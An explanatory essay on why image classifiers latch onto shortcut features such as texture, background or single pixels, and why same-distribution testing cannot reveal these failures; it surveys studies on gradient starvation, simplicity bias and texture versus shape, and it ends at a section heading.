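# Why image classifiers use any signal that separates the labels, and why testing cannot cover the images they will meet

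## What the argument claims and how image classifiers are trained

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "leopard" or "sofa", usually with a score for each possible label. In a modern classifier, the rules for telling a leopard from a sofa come from training rather than from a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the program until its labels agree with the ones people attached to a large collection of pictures. Critics have argued since the mid-2010s that the resulting rules often rest on something other than the object in the picture, and that testing cannot find all the pictures on which they will fail.

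In an early example, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Artem Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a freely available classifier of the time. CaffeNet labeled it a jaguar (class 290). He also tried services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, and none recognized the sofa, though he admitted that he had cheated a bit by rotating the picture 90 degrees in some of these trials.

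He guesses that the network learned to rely on spots because they were enough to classify almost every training picture. A classifier can separate jaguars, leopards and cheetahs by their coats alone. A jaguar has large rosettes with a small black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots and no rosettes. The coat is also easier to use than the outline, which changes from photograph to photograph as a leopard curls up, turns its back or hides its paws. The spots are visible in nearly all the photographs, and leopard-print sofas, which would make spots an unreliable signal, rarely appear.

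The evidence is one photograph, and Khurshudov's explanation is a guess, since he did not look inside the networks. The sofa was also standing on its end, which could have affected the result regardless of the leopard print. But his guess is about what training rewards, and the arithmetic of training supports it fairly well.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers for each pixel (its red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers in all. The label is a position in a fixed list. Between the two stands a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a picture $x$ the calculation produces a raw score $z_k$ for every label $k$, and a standard formula turns the raw scores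 into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_\theta(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These scores always add up to one across the labels on the list, so the classifier cannot report that an image fits none of them unless its builders add that option. Khurshudov makes the same complaint, arguing that a person who sees none of the strokes that make up a digit concludes that the thing is not a digit, whereas the classifier puts it into the closest category even if the likeness is negligible.

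Training needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual one is the *cross-entropy loss*. For $N$ training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In words: take the score that the classifier gave to the correct label, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all the pictures. A correct label with a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1. A correct label with a score of 0.01 costs about 4.6. *Gradient descent* then works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

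$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the slopes from a small random batch of pictures, takes a step, and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

The loss depends on the pixels only through the score for the correct label. It has no term for the animal's outline, or for whether the evidence came from the animal at all. Two classifiers that give the same scores to the training pictures have the same loss, even if one relies on paws and jaws and the other on spots that could also appear on upholstery.

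The size of the training collection matters for the sofa. ImageNet, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) describes as a large collection of images organised into a hierarchy of nouns, has been the standard one for most of the research on this question. Its contest version has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, according to Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), so roughly 1,200 for each category. Suppose that exactly one of the 1.2 million shows a leopard-print sofa, and that a rule based on spots gives the correct label there a score of only 0.001. The picture costs 6.9. Spread over 1.2 million pictures, that adds about six millionths to the average loss, while the same rule lowers the loss on thousands of photographs of spotted cats. (A large network can also simply memorise the one sofa. That removes even the six millionths and does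 nothing for the next sofa.)

Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A *convolutional network*, or CNN, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. CaffeNet and AlexNet are CNNs. A *vision transformer* cuts the picture into square patches and, in each layer, updates its description of each patch with information from all the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect each other from the first layer. People train both kinds with the same loss, described above.

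### Passing the test without learning the intended rule

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training pictures, so engineers do not rely on the training loss alone. Before training, they split the collection at random, then train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This is called a *same-distribution test* because the test pictures were produced and selected in the same way as the training pictures. Nearly every published accuracy figure for an image classifier comes from such a test.

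A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows what such a test misses. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the stars and moons in other places. It had learned to tell them apart only by their position.

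They use the example to sort the possible rules by how widely each one works. The second row, plain memorisation, is the simplest case of what they call overfitting.

| Rule for telling a star from a moon | Fits the training pictures | Passes a same-distribution test | Works when position and size vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | no | no | no |
| Recall each training picture individually | yes | no | no |
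| Go by position in the frame | yes | yes | no |
| Count the white pixels (the moons are smaller) | yes | yes | no |
| Go by shape | yes | yes | yes |

A same-distribution test detects memorisation, which is its purpose. It cannot distinguish between the rules in the bottom three rows, because position, pixel count and shape all give the right answer on every test picture. The network could not have distinguished between them during training either, because nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, even though the people who made them had shape in mind. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on who is judging. They add that for hard problems nobody can write the intended rule down, which is why people use learning from examples instead.

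A *feature* is any property that a model can compute from the pixels and use to choose a label, whether or not people can see it. The number of white pixels is a feature, and so is a faint trace left by a camera's sensor. A *core feature* is part of what the label means, as a cow's shape is part of what "cow" means. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. Grass is a standard example, because cows mostly stand on it in photographs and some classifiers fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Photographs of cows on beaches are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on.

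The leopard's spots fit this scheme badly. They belong to leopards more than grass belongs to cows, yet a classifier that relies on them gets the sofa wrong, just as it would with a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with an image of a cat that has an elephant's skin. They answer that the skin is a real attribute of the elephant and that the mistake is to treat one attribute as the definition, which seems right. So a classifier can go wrong by using a feature unrelated to the object, or by using a real feature of the object without the others that should go with it.

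When people say that a network uses the most "salient" signal, they can mean the one that is easiest for the network to extract and use, or the one that is most striking to a person. *Availability* is the better word for ease of use by the network, which is separate from how reliably the feature predicts the label. Spots are salient in both senses, but other signals are salient in only one. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories, gave confident answers with 95% of the picture masked, from patterns that look like nonsense to people. People therefore can't reliably guess a network's rule from what stands out to them in the photographs.

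### The argument as a chain of premises

1. Training rewards a classifier for separating the labelled pictures, and for nothing else.
2. In any real collection, many different signals separate the labels.
3. The signals that a network comes to rely on often differ from the ones a person would use.
4. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set contains the same signals, so a high score does not show which of them the network relies on.
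5. The natural images outside the training and test sets (natural images being those a camera could record of the real world) are far too many and too varied for anyone to list, let alone test.
6. Therefore some failures will be ones that nobody foresaw.

No single author makes the whole argument. The first four steps are close to what Geirhos and colleagues say. The fifth draws most on the vision researchers Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, who call the problem a combinatorial explosion because the possible combinations of objects, positions, lighting and backgrounds multiply. Khurshudov reached the conclusion without counting combinations. He wrote that leopard-print sofas are "inevitable", considering all the things that people paint in different patterns.

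David Chapman (2025), a former AI researcher who now writes about the field's methods, supplies a mechanism for the second and third premises. According to the published summary of his chapter on image classifiers, their power comes from massive parallelism, meaning that the network checks for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. If that is right, the story about the sofa is slightly oversimplified, because the network would have no single rule that equates spots with big cats. It would weigh many small pieces of evidence, some for cushions and armrests and many more for rosettes, and in this photograph the rosettes outweighed the rest. Khurshudov allows that adding enough such sofas to the training set would surely help with the sofas, but on Chapman's account it would adjust the weights of only a few patterns and leave the others as they were.

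Chapman's summary also counts image classifiers as a case in which people can work out what a network is doing, which is more hopeful than the argument may sound. *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an earlier essay on his site Meaningness about AI in general, helps explain why that would matter. How well a machine does one job is poor evidence of how well it would do similar jobs until one knows how it does the first. A dishwasher, for example, gets glasses shinier than a person can. Someone who had only seen an advertisement for one might imagine a robot at the sink and expect it to vacuum the floor as well, but someone who knows that it is a box that sprays hot water would not.

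The premises are not equally secure. The first nearly restates the formula, but it describes only what training rewards, and what a network learns depends on more than that. Geirhos and colleagues list the network's design, the training data and the optimisation method alongside the loss, and note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers make a stronger claim in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, that convolutional networks trained directly on raw pixels learn whatever feature predicts the category within the dataset. The third premise has to be tested by experiment, and its best-known evidence is disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed that texture matters more than shape to these networks, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*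 (2025) denies it.

The fifth premise, that nobody can test every input, also supports the conclusion only when combined with the third. A huge space of untested images is a problem only for a classifier whose rule differs from the intended one. Nobody has tried a pocket calculator on every pair of numbers, but people trust its sums because it follows the rule of addition. If a better way of training produced classifiers that relied on core features, there would be just as many untested images, but the argument would lose most of its force.

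The conclusion is weak because "some failures" specifies neither how often they happen nor how severe they are. A classifier that failed unexpectedly once in a hundred million images would satisfy it. That rate is tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but possibly not for controlling a car's brakes. Drawing practical conclusions from the argument therefore requires evidence about how often unexpected failures happen and how bad they are.

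## Why training favours any signal that separates the labels

Training that rewards only correct labels does not favour the right evidence. If grass and the shape of a cow both predict the label "cow", training rewards a classifier for using either. Classifiers so often use the wrong evidence partly because gradient descent builds up some features much faster than others, and learning a fast feature can almost entirely prevent the network from learning a slow one.

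### What a training step responds to

With only two labels, the cross-entropy loss takes a simpler form. Write the correct label as $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier produce one score $f(x)$, positive for one label and negative for the other. The product $m = y f(x)$ is the *margin*. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence in that answer. The loss on one picture is

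$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

Suppose that the classifier is *linear*, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of features, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$. A step of gradient descent on this picture then changes the weight of feature $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} \cdot y\,x_j$$

The step size $\eta$ is the same for every feature. The fraction measures how wrong the classifier is on this picture. It is one half when the classifier gives both labels equal probability and close to zero when it gives the correct label a probability close to one. The last factor is the size of the feature in this picture, positive if the feature points towards the correct label and negative if it points away. Nothing in the product depends on whether feature $j$ is a hoof, a patch of grass or a faint trace left by the camera.

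A deep network builds its features during training, so its formula is longer, but it still multiplies the same error fraction by the score's sensitivity to each parameter. Both formulas favour a feature that is large and points the same way across pictures.

### A worked example

Suppose that grass and the cow's shape both indicate the correct label $y$ in every training picture, but the numbers describing the grass are four times as large. The shortcut, grass, has the value $4y$, and the core feature, shape, has the value $y$. A linear classifier starts training with both weights at zero.

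Every step adds four times as much to the weight for grass as to the weight for shape, so the weight for grass stays four times as large. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its value. The value for grass is also four times as large, so grass contributes 16 times as much to the score as shape does.

If training stops when the total margin is 4, the classifier is about 98% confident in the correct label. Grass contributes $4 \times 16/17 = 3.76$ of that margin and shape contributes $4/17 = 0.24$. For a cow on a beach, the two features favour opposite labels, so the margin is $4/17 - 4 \times 16/17 = -3.53$ and the classifier gives the wrong label with about 97% confidence. Other amplitudes give the following results at the same total margin.

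| Amplitude of the shortcut relative to the core feature | Shortcut's share of the margin | Core feature's share | Confidence in the wrong label when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 50% (a tie) |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 4 | 3.76 | 0.24 | 97% |
| 8 | 3.94 | 0.06 | 98% |

More training on the same pictures doesn't help, because the ratio stays at 16 to 1 as the total margin grows. At a margin of 8, the classifier mislabels the cow on the beach with 99.9% confidence, though it gets every picture right in a test drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures.

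### Gradient starvation

In this example, the classifier learns the core feature, shape, slowly from the start, and the presence of grass slows that learning further. The updates for both features are multiplied by the same error fraction, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018 by the time the total margin reaches 4. Grass has made the classifier confident, so almost no error is left for learning the shape. If shape had been the only feature, the same amount of training would have brought its contribution to about 1.17, five times what it reaches alongside grass.

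Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. In their version the advantage came from frequency: features present in more examples of a class slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the network responds to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

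$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one feature stronger makes the network respond less to the other. The shrinking core share in the table above is the same pattern at a fixed margin. The paper proves that starvation happens under cross-entropy when one of two features is stronger and the training examples couple them. The proof covers two labels, two features and very wide networks whose behaviour stays close to linear in their parameters.

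Their demonstration uses points on a plane instead of pictures. The two classes form interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary between them that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shift the points slightly, so that a straight line can just separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. The horizontal position is now enough to tell the classes apart, and the network relies on it and ignores the vertical one. Its new boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting all fail to restore the curve.

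Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature in training is also dominant in the images the classifier will meet in use, starving the weaker features protects it from learning coincidences in the training set. Depending on the data, the features that starvation suppresses may be core features or meaningless coincidences.

### Predictivity and availability

So far, "strong" has described both features that are nearly always right and features that are large and easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) criticises the starvation account for mixing these two properties, and its experiments vary them separately. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. *Availability*, the ease of use mentioned earlier, here covers everything that makes a model more likely to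 use a feature than its predictivity would justify.

They generate artificial data from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the potential shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. For an example with label $y$, they draw the pair from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$(z_s, z_c) \mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left( \begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix} \right)$$

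The sign of each number predicts the label correctly with probability $\rho_i$, called its predictivity. The distance $\mu_i$ between the centre of a class and zero determines $\rho_i$. A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu_i = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu_i = 1.04$. Because the two classes overlap, even the best possible rule makes some mistakes.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. Each is multiplied by an amplitude $\alpha_i$ and spread along a random direction $w_i$ in a list of 100 numbers, and the input is the sum:

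$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Raising $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how often it predicts the correct label. A second method, called nesting, passes a feature through layers of random nonlinear functions, which makes it harder to extract from the input.

To measure what a trained network uses, they give it 900 probes that cover the possible combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ evenly, and compare its answers with the signs of the two features:

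$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right| \right)$$

With each answer $\hat{y}_i$ coded as 0 or 1, the score runs from $-1$ (only the core feature) to $+1$ (only the shortcut). Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, since it does carry information. They therefore subtract the reliance of the statistically best classifier for the same data:

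$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The main experiments use 3,200 training examples, a core predictivity of 0.9 and a correlation $\sigma_{sc}$ of 0.6. When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. The network relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude. The optimal classifier for those data would have given the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. One network that Hermann and colleagues plot against the optimal classifier has a bias of 0.53, on a scale where zero is ideal.

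A ratio of 64 is extreme, and the result at that setting shows only that availability *can* override predictivity. The effects of the network's design are more general. With the data held fixed, deeper networks had a larger bias, as did networks with nonlinear activation functions. These functions are simple operations between layers that let a network compute more than a weighted sum. Networks without them were nearly unbiased, but even a single hidden layer of *ReLU* units (which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero) produced a bias. As expected, networks also relied more on a shallow feature than on a deeply nested one.

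#### Circles and squares

The next test used actual images, each containing a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions. The circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core feature. Area replaced amplitude, with the circle covering between one and five times as many pixels as the square. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle's area increased. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

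Photographs often show more background than object, so a fourfold difference in area is ordinary. This test therefore applies to photographs more directly than one with an amplitude ratio of 64.

It built on an experiment by Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They trained a ResNet-18 on classes that each combined two of ten simple features (colours, shapes and textures), then showed it images that combined features from different classes. The network tended to choose the class of whichever feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, its preferences reversed. Making a feature's colour vary more, or leaving the feature out of some training images, weakened the network's preference for it. After controlling for size and noise, they found no general preference for colour, shape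 or texture.

#### The kernel theory

Hermann and colleagues also explain mathematically why linear and nonlinear networks differ. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as *kernel regression*, a method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The *kernel* is the formula for that similarity, and it depends on the network's activation function. For a linear network, it is the dot product of the two inputs. For a ReLU network, it depends on the angle between them in a more complicated way.

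They then ask how much the learned function would change if someone slightly rescaled one feature, and call the answer the sensitivity $\zeta_i$ to that feature. In the linear case the sensitivities to the two features are always equal in size, whatever the amplitudes $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the ReLU case they differ, and the difference has the sign of

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

So amplitude and predictivity trade off by multiplication. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the one with the greater amplitude. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, then by the formula the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplitude exceeds only about 1.24 times the other's.

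There is reason to be cautious about that figure, because the derivation covers only networks with one hidden layer, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class is tightly clustered. The difference between the sensitivities also appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theory gives the direction of the bias but very little idea of its size. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a much broader claim than they prove.

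### Why linear models are unbiased in one case and biased in another

The linear classifier in the worked example produced a 16 to 1 imbalance, while Hermann's linear models had almost none. Both results are correct, because the data differ.

In Hermann's data the classes overlap. No choice of weights gets every example right, and there is a single best compromise between the errors. That compromise does not depend on amplitude: if someone multiplies a feature by four, the best weight for it falls to a quarter, and its contribution to the score stays the same. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches the compromise from any starting point. (A feature of low amplitude takes longer to get its proper weight, which may account for some of the small bias that remains.)

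In the worked example, both features predict the label correctly on every picture, so infinitely many combinations of weights fit the training data equally well, including one that uses only the cow's shape. Which combination the classifier learns depends on the path gradient descent takes from its starting point, and amplitude determines that path.

Overlap is unusual in object recognition. People can normally tell whether a picture shows a cow, so some core feature gets the label right nearly every time, and large networks usually fit their training pictures almost perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation using data in which the core feature is always right and the shortcut is right only 90% of the time. A classifier that already uses the core feature therefore has nothing to gain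 from the shortcut.

Each input in the experiment has 300 numbers. One is the shortcut, multiplied by 10, one is the core feature, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy in training. On test examples where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was less than 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The training loss was around a billionth, so the procedure had not got stuck on a solution that fit the training data poorly.

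Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins grow, even after every answer is right, and gradient descent on a linear model drifts towards the *max-margin* solution, which achieves a margin of at least 1 on every example with the smallest possible weights. The shortcut feature, multiplied by 10, needs a weight of only 0.1 to supply a margin of 1, whereas the core feature needs a weight of 1, so using the shortcut keeps the weights smaller. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 of the 1,000 training examples, and the model classifies those correctly by fitting their random noise, which amounts to memorising them.

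New examples have new noise, so what the model memorised in training doesn't help with them. The model got about 90% of new examples right when the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% when it did not. If the shortcut were still right nine times out of ten, as in training, overall accuracy would be about 84%. A developer who saw only that number might conclude that the task was somewhat hard. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's amplitude is large enough.

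Their remedy is a loss that penalises margins above some threshold. In the linear task, if there are more examples than dimensions, only a model that uses the core feature alone can give every example the same margin. They report that such losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

Their title blames cross-entropy, which seems fair for this linear task, but cross-entropy is only one of several causes of shortcut learning. Ordinary squared error is lowest when every margin equals exactly 1, so it should lead to the core feature in the linear task. It would not help in the worked example, where grass and shape agree on every picture and either can produce equal margins. Hermann's networks were also trained with squared error, and the nonlinear ones were still biased.

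### Simple features, and features of a single pixel

A feature's availability depends on its simplicity as well as its amplitude and area. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives simplicity a testable definition: a feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie on the right and negative ones on the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

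*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find the simple rule first, and many researchers think it explains why large networks do so well on new data. Shah and colleagues found that it can be extreme. They made images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle underneath. In one class, the digit was always 0 and the vehicle was always a car. In the other, the digit was always 1 and the vehicle was always a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks learned the task perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles between pictures, the networks' answers did not change. When they shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to chance. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, learned to tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

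A test on artificial data gave a still more damaging result. The simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, and every complex feature allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same kind used the complex features and scored 100%. So the easy signal lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data. The networks trained with the simple feature scored above 98% on their training data, which means they must have memorised many of the exceptions, much as Puli's linear model did.

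These results don't fit the max-margin explanation well. In Shah's data, the boundary with the largest distance from the examples would combine many features, but the networks learned a simple boundary with a much smaller distance. The drift towards large margins explains the linear case well, but it probably isn't the general reason for shortcuts in deep networks.

Area is a poor guide to which feature a network relies on when the features differ greatly in difficulty. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) made images from two patterns side by side, either of which was enough to separate the classes. They generated each pattern with a *cellular automaton*, a rule that computes each pixel from a few pixels in the row above. Rules with more neighbours or more possible pixel values were harder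 to learn. The networks' accuracy mostly tracked the easier pattern, even when it filled only a fifth of the image. When the two patterns were about equally difficult, the networks did worse than with the easier one alone.

A feature can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop strangers from training networks on other people's pictures. For each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in all the category's training pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures scored 15.6% on normal test pictures, compared with 94.0% for one trained on the originals. Guessing would score 10%. A small vision transformer fell from 87.5% to 18.2%.

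The formula for a training step helps explain this. The altered pixel always has the same position and value, so every picture in the category pushes the weights in the same direction. A cow's outline, by contrast, falls on different pixels in each picture. Availability therefore depends on consistency as well as size and simplicity, and nobody has a formula that combines the three for ordinary images.

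### Exceptions, and when they come

If a perfect shortcut leaves a network no error from which to learn anything else, exceptions to the shortcut should help it learn other features. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by blending artificial textures, one for each category, into CIFAR-10 pictures. They varied how often the texture matched the picture's category, then tested the classifiers on pictures whose texture belonged to a different category from the object.

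In one version, they kept existing networks fixed and trained only a new final layer. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 57% when the texture had matched only at chance, 45% when it had matched three times in four, and 11% when it had always matched. Most of the drop came when the last exceptions were removed, as the starvation account would suggest, although a texture that was usually right still did some harm in these tests.

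Training a network first on pictures with unreliable textures gave it less lasting resistance to texture than the researchers had hoped. When they trained whole networks in this way, those whose texture had matched the object only as often as chance chose the texture's category in 7% of conflicting pictures, against 75% for those whose texture had matched three times in four. After one pass through pictures with a perfectly reliable texture, the resistant networks chose the texture's category in 83% of cases, and after 48 passes they always did. These networks were not very good to begin with (the resistant ones recognised only about 30% of the objects in conflicting pictures), so a stronger network might keep its resistance for longer.

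A different 2026 paper tries to say exactly what a shortcut is. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that researchers have used at least three definitions: a feature that fails under distribution shift, a feature without a causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features in a given classifier. Take coloured digits where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Collect pairs of pictures that differ in colour but belong to the same digit class, and pairs that share a colour but belong to different digit classes. In each collection, compute how often the classifier gives both pictures the same answer, minus how often they really have the same label. Call the results $S_{\text{colour}}$ and $S_{\text{digit}}$. Then

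$$\text{shortcut bias} = \frac{S_{\text{digit}} - S_{\text{colour}}}{2}$$

A classifier that uses only colour gives the two images in each pair different answers in the first collection and the same answer in the second. It therefore scores $-1$ on the first and $+1$ on the second, and its bias is 1. Colour counts as a shortcut relative to the digit whenever the bias is positive.

An advantage of this definition is that one can calculate it. Li and colleagues prove from it that a core feature can never be a shortcut, and that any classifier with some errors has at least one shortcut. The second result means little more than that the classifier is sometimes wrong, because the classifier's own answer is also a property computed from the pixels, and if the classifier makes mistakes, that answer is almost automatically a shortcut by this definition.

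Their experiments are more informative. On coloured digits, the network learned colour early in training and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias towards colour, and training with smaller batches reduced it. In their theory, this reduction comes from the randomness of the training steps, but the theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

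### From toy data to photographs

Nearly all of these results come from data that researchers built for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that people study simplicity bias on partly artificial pictures, where they know what the features are, because there is no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold more widely, and Lei and colleagues doubt that their patterns capture all the variety of real photographs. Even the CIFAR-10 experiments with textures and single pixels, which used real photographs, tested signals that researchers had added.

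Hermann and colleagues also came closest to testing ordinary photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for the statistically best classifier. A test on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the other one. "Attractive" is an odd choice, since it is hard to say what the right rule for attractiveness would be.

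They conclude from the excess reliance that the background is more available than the bird. This would be circular on its own, because they define availability by excess reliance, but they also have evidence from changing the backgrounds and the size of the birds. When they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background, the networks identified more of the birds on the wrong background. Similar changes affected a larger network that had already trained on ImageNet, although the earlier training seemed to help it.

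So the direction of the effect carries over to pictures of real birds in real scenery, if not quite to unedited photographs. The size of the effect in the worked example does not, because the 16 to 1 ratio there follows from an amplitude ratio of four, and none of these experiments measures the corresponding ratio between the grass and the cow in an ordinary collection of photographs.

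## Texture, local parts and whole shape: which do classifiers use?

A network will use an easy signal when a researcher adds one to its training pictures, but it is harder to establish which signals it learns from ordinary photographs. For several years the best-known answer was texture, meaning that a network trained on ImageNet recognises a cat by its fur and makes little use of its outline. Work from 2025 and 2026 disputes this, largely because the early experiments did not separate texture from the shapes of small parts.

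*Texture* here means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. *Local shape* is the form of a small part, such as the curve of a beak. *Global shape* is the arrangement of the parts into a whole animal or object.

### Silhouettes, glass animals and sawtooth edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface of something else. One picture showed a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another showed an aeroplane covered in otter fur. They gave the pictures to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its top-ranked label, out of 1,000, matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. Its top three labels for the furry aeroplane were, in order, "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

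Members of the same group later wrote, in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), that the networks had classified by texture when the two cues conflicted. The counts support that only weakly. When Baker and colleagues compared the scores of the two labels directly, the texture label was ahead in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. The kind of object made a much bigger difference, with the shape label ahead for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. One possible explanation they give, which fits Khurshudov's sofa, is that training may teach a network to discount texture for furniture, because sofas come in any upholstery, and to rely on it for cats, because a leopard's coat hardly varies.

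VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of the 40 objects when they were shown as plain black silhouettes. The number fell to 7 when the same shapes were white on black, and to 9 when they were red on white (it labeled a red cannon "fire engine"). The network did worst on line drawings, with 2 of 40 right in the top five, and on photographs of glass figurines, with 2 of 20. Its top five included "envelope" for 19 of the 40 line drawings, presumably because thin black lines on white look like an addressed envelope.

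Getting half the silhouettes right is far better than chance, so the network must have used something about their contours. To find out what, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. For the first, they cut up the object and rearranged its parts. The right label stayed in the network's top five for five of the six, while ten students who saw the pictures for one second recognised only 23% of them. For the second, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. The network failed on these, but people had no difficulty. The researchers concluded that the network used short stretches of contour and had no access to the overall shape.

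Six silhouettes is a very small sample. The network's score for the right label was also, on average, more than twice as high on the intact silhouettes as on the rearranged ones. "No access" is therefore too strong, but the contrast with the students is still striking.

### The cue-conflict test

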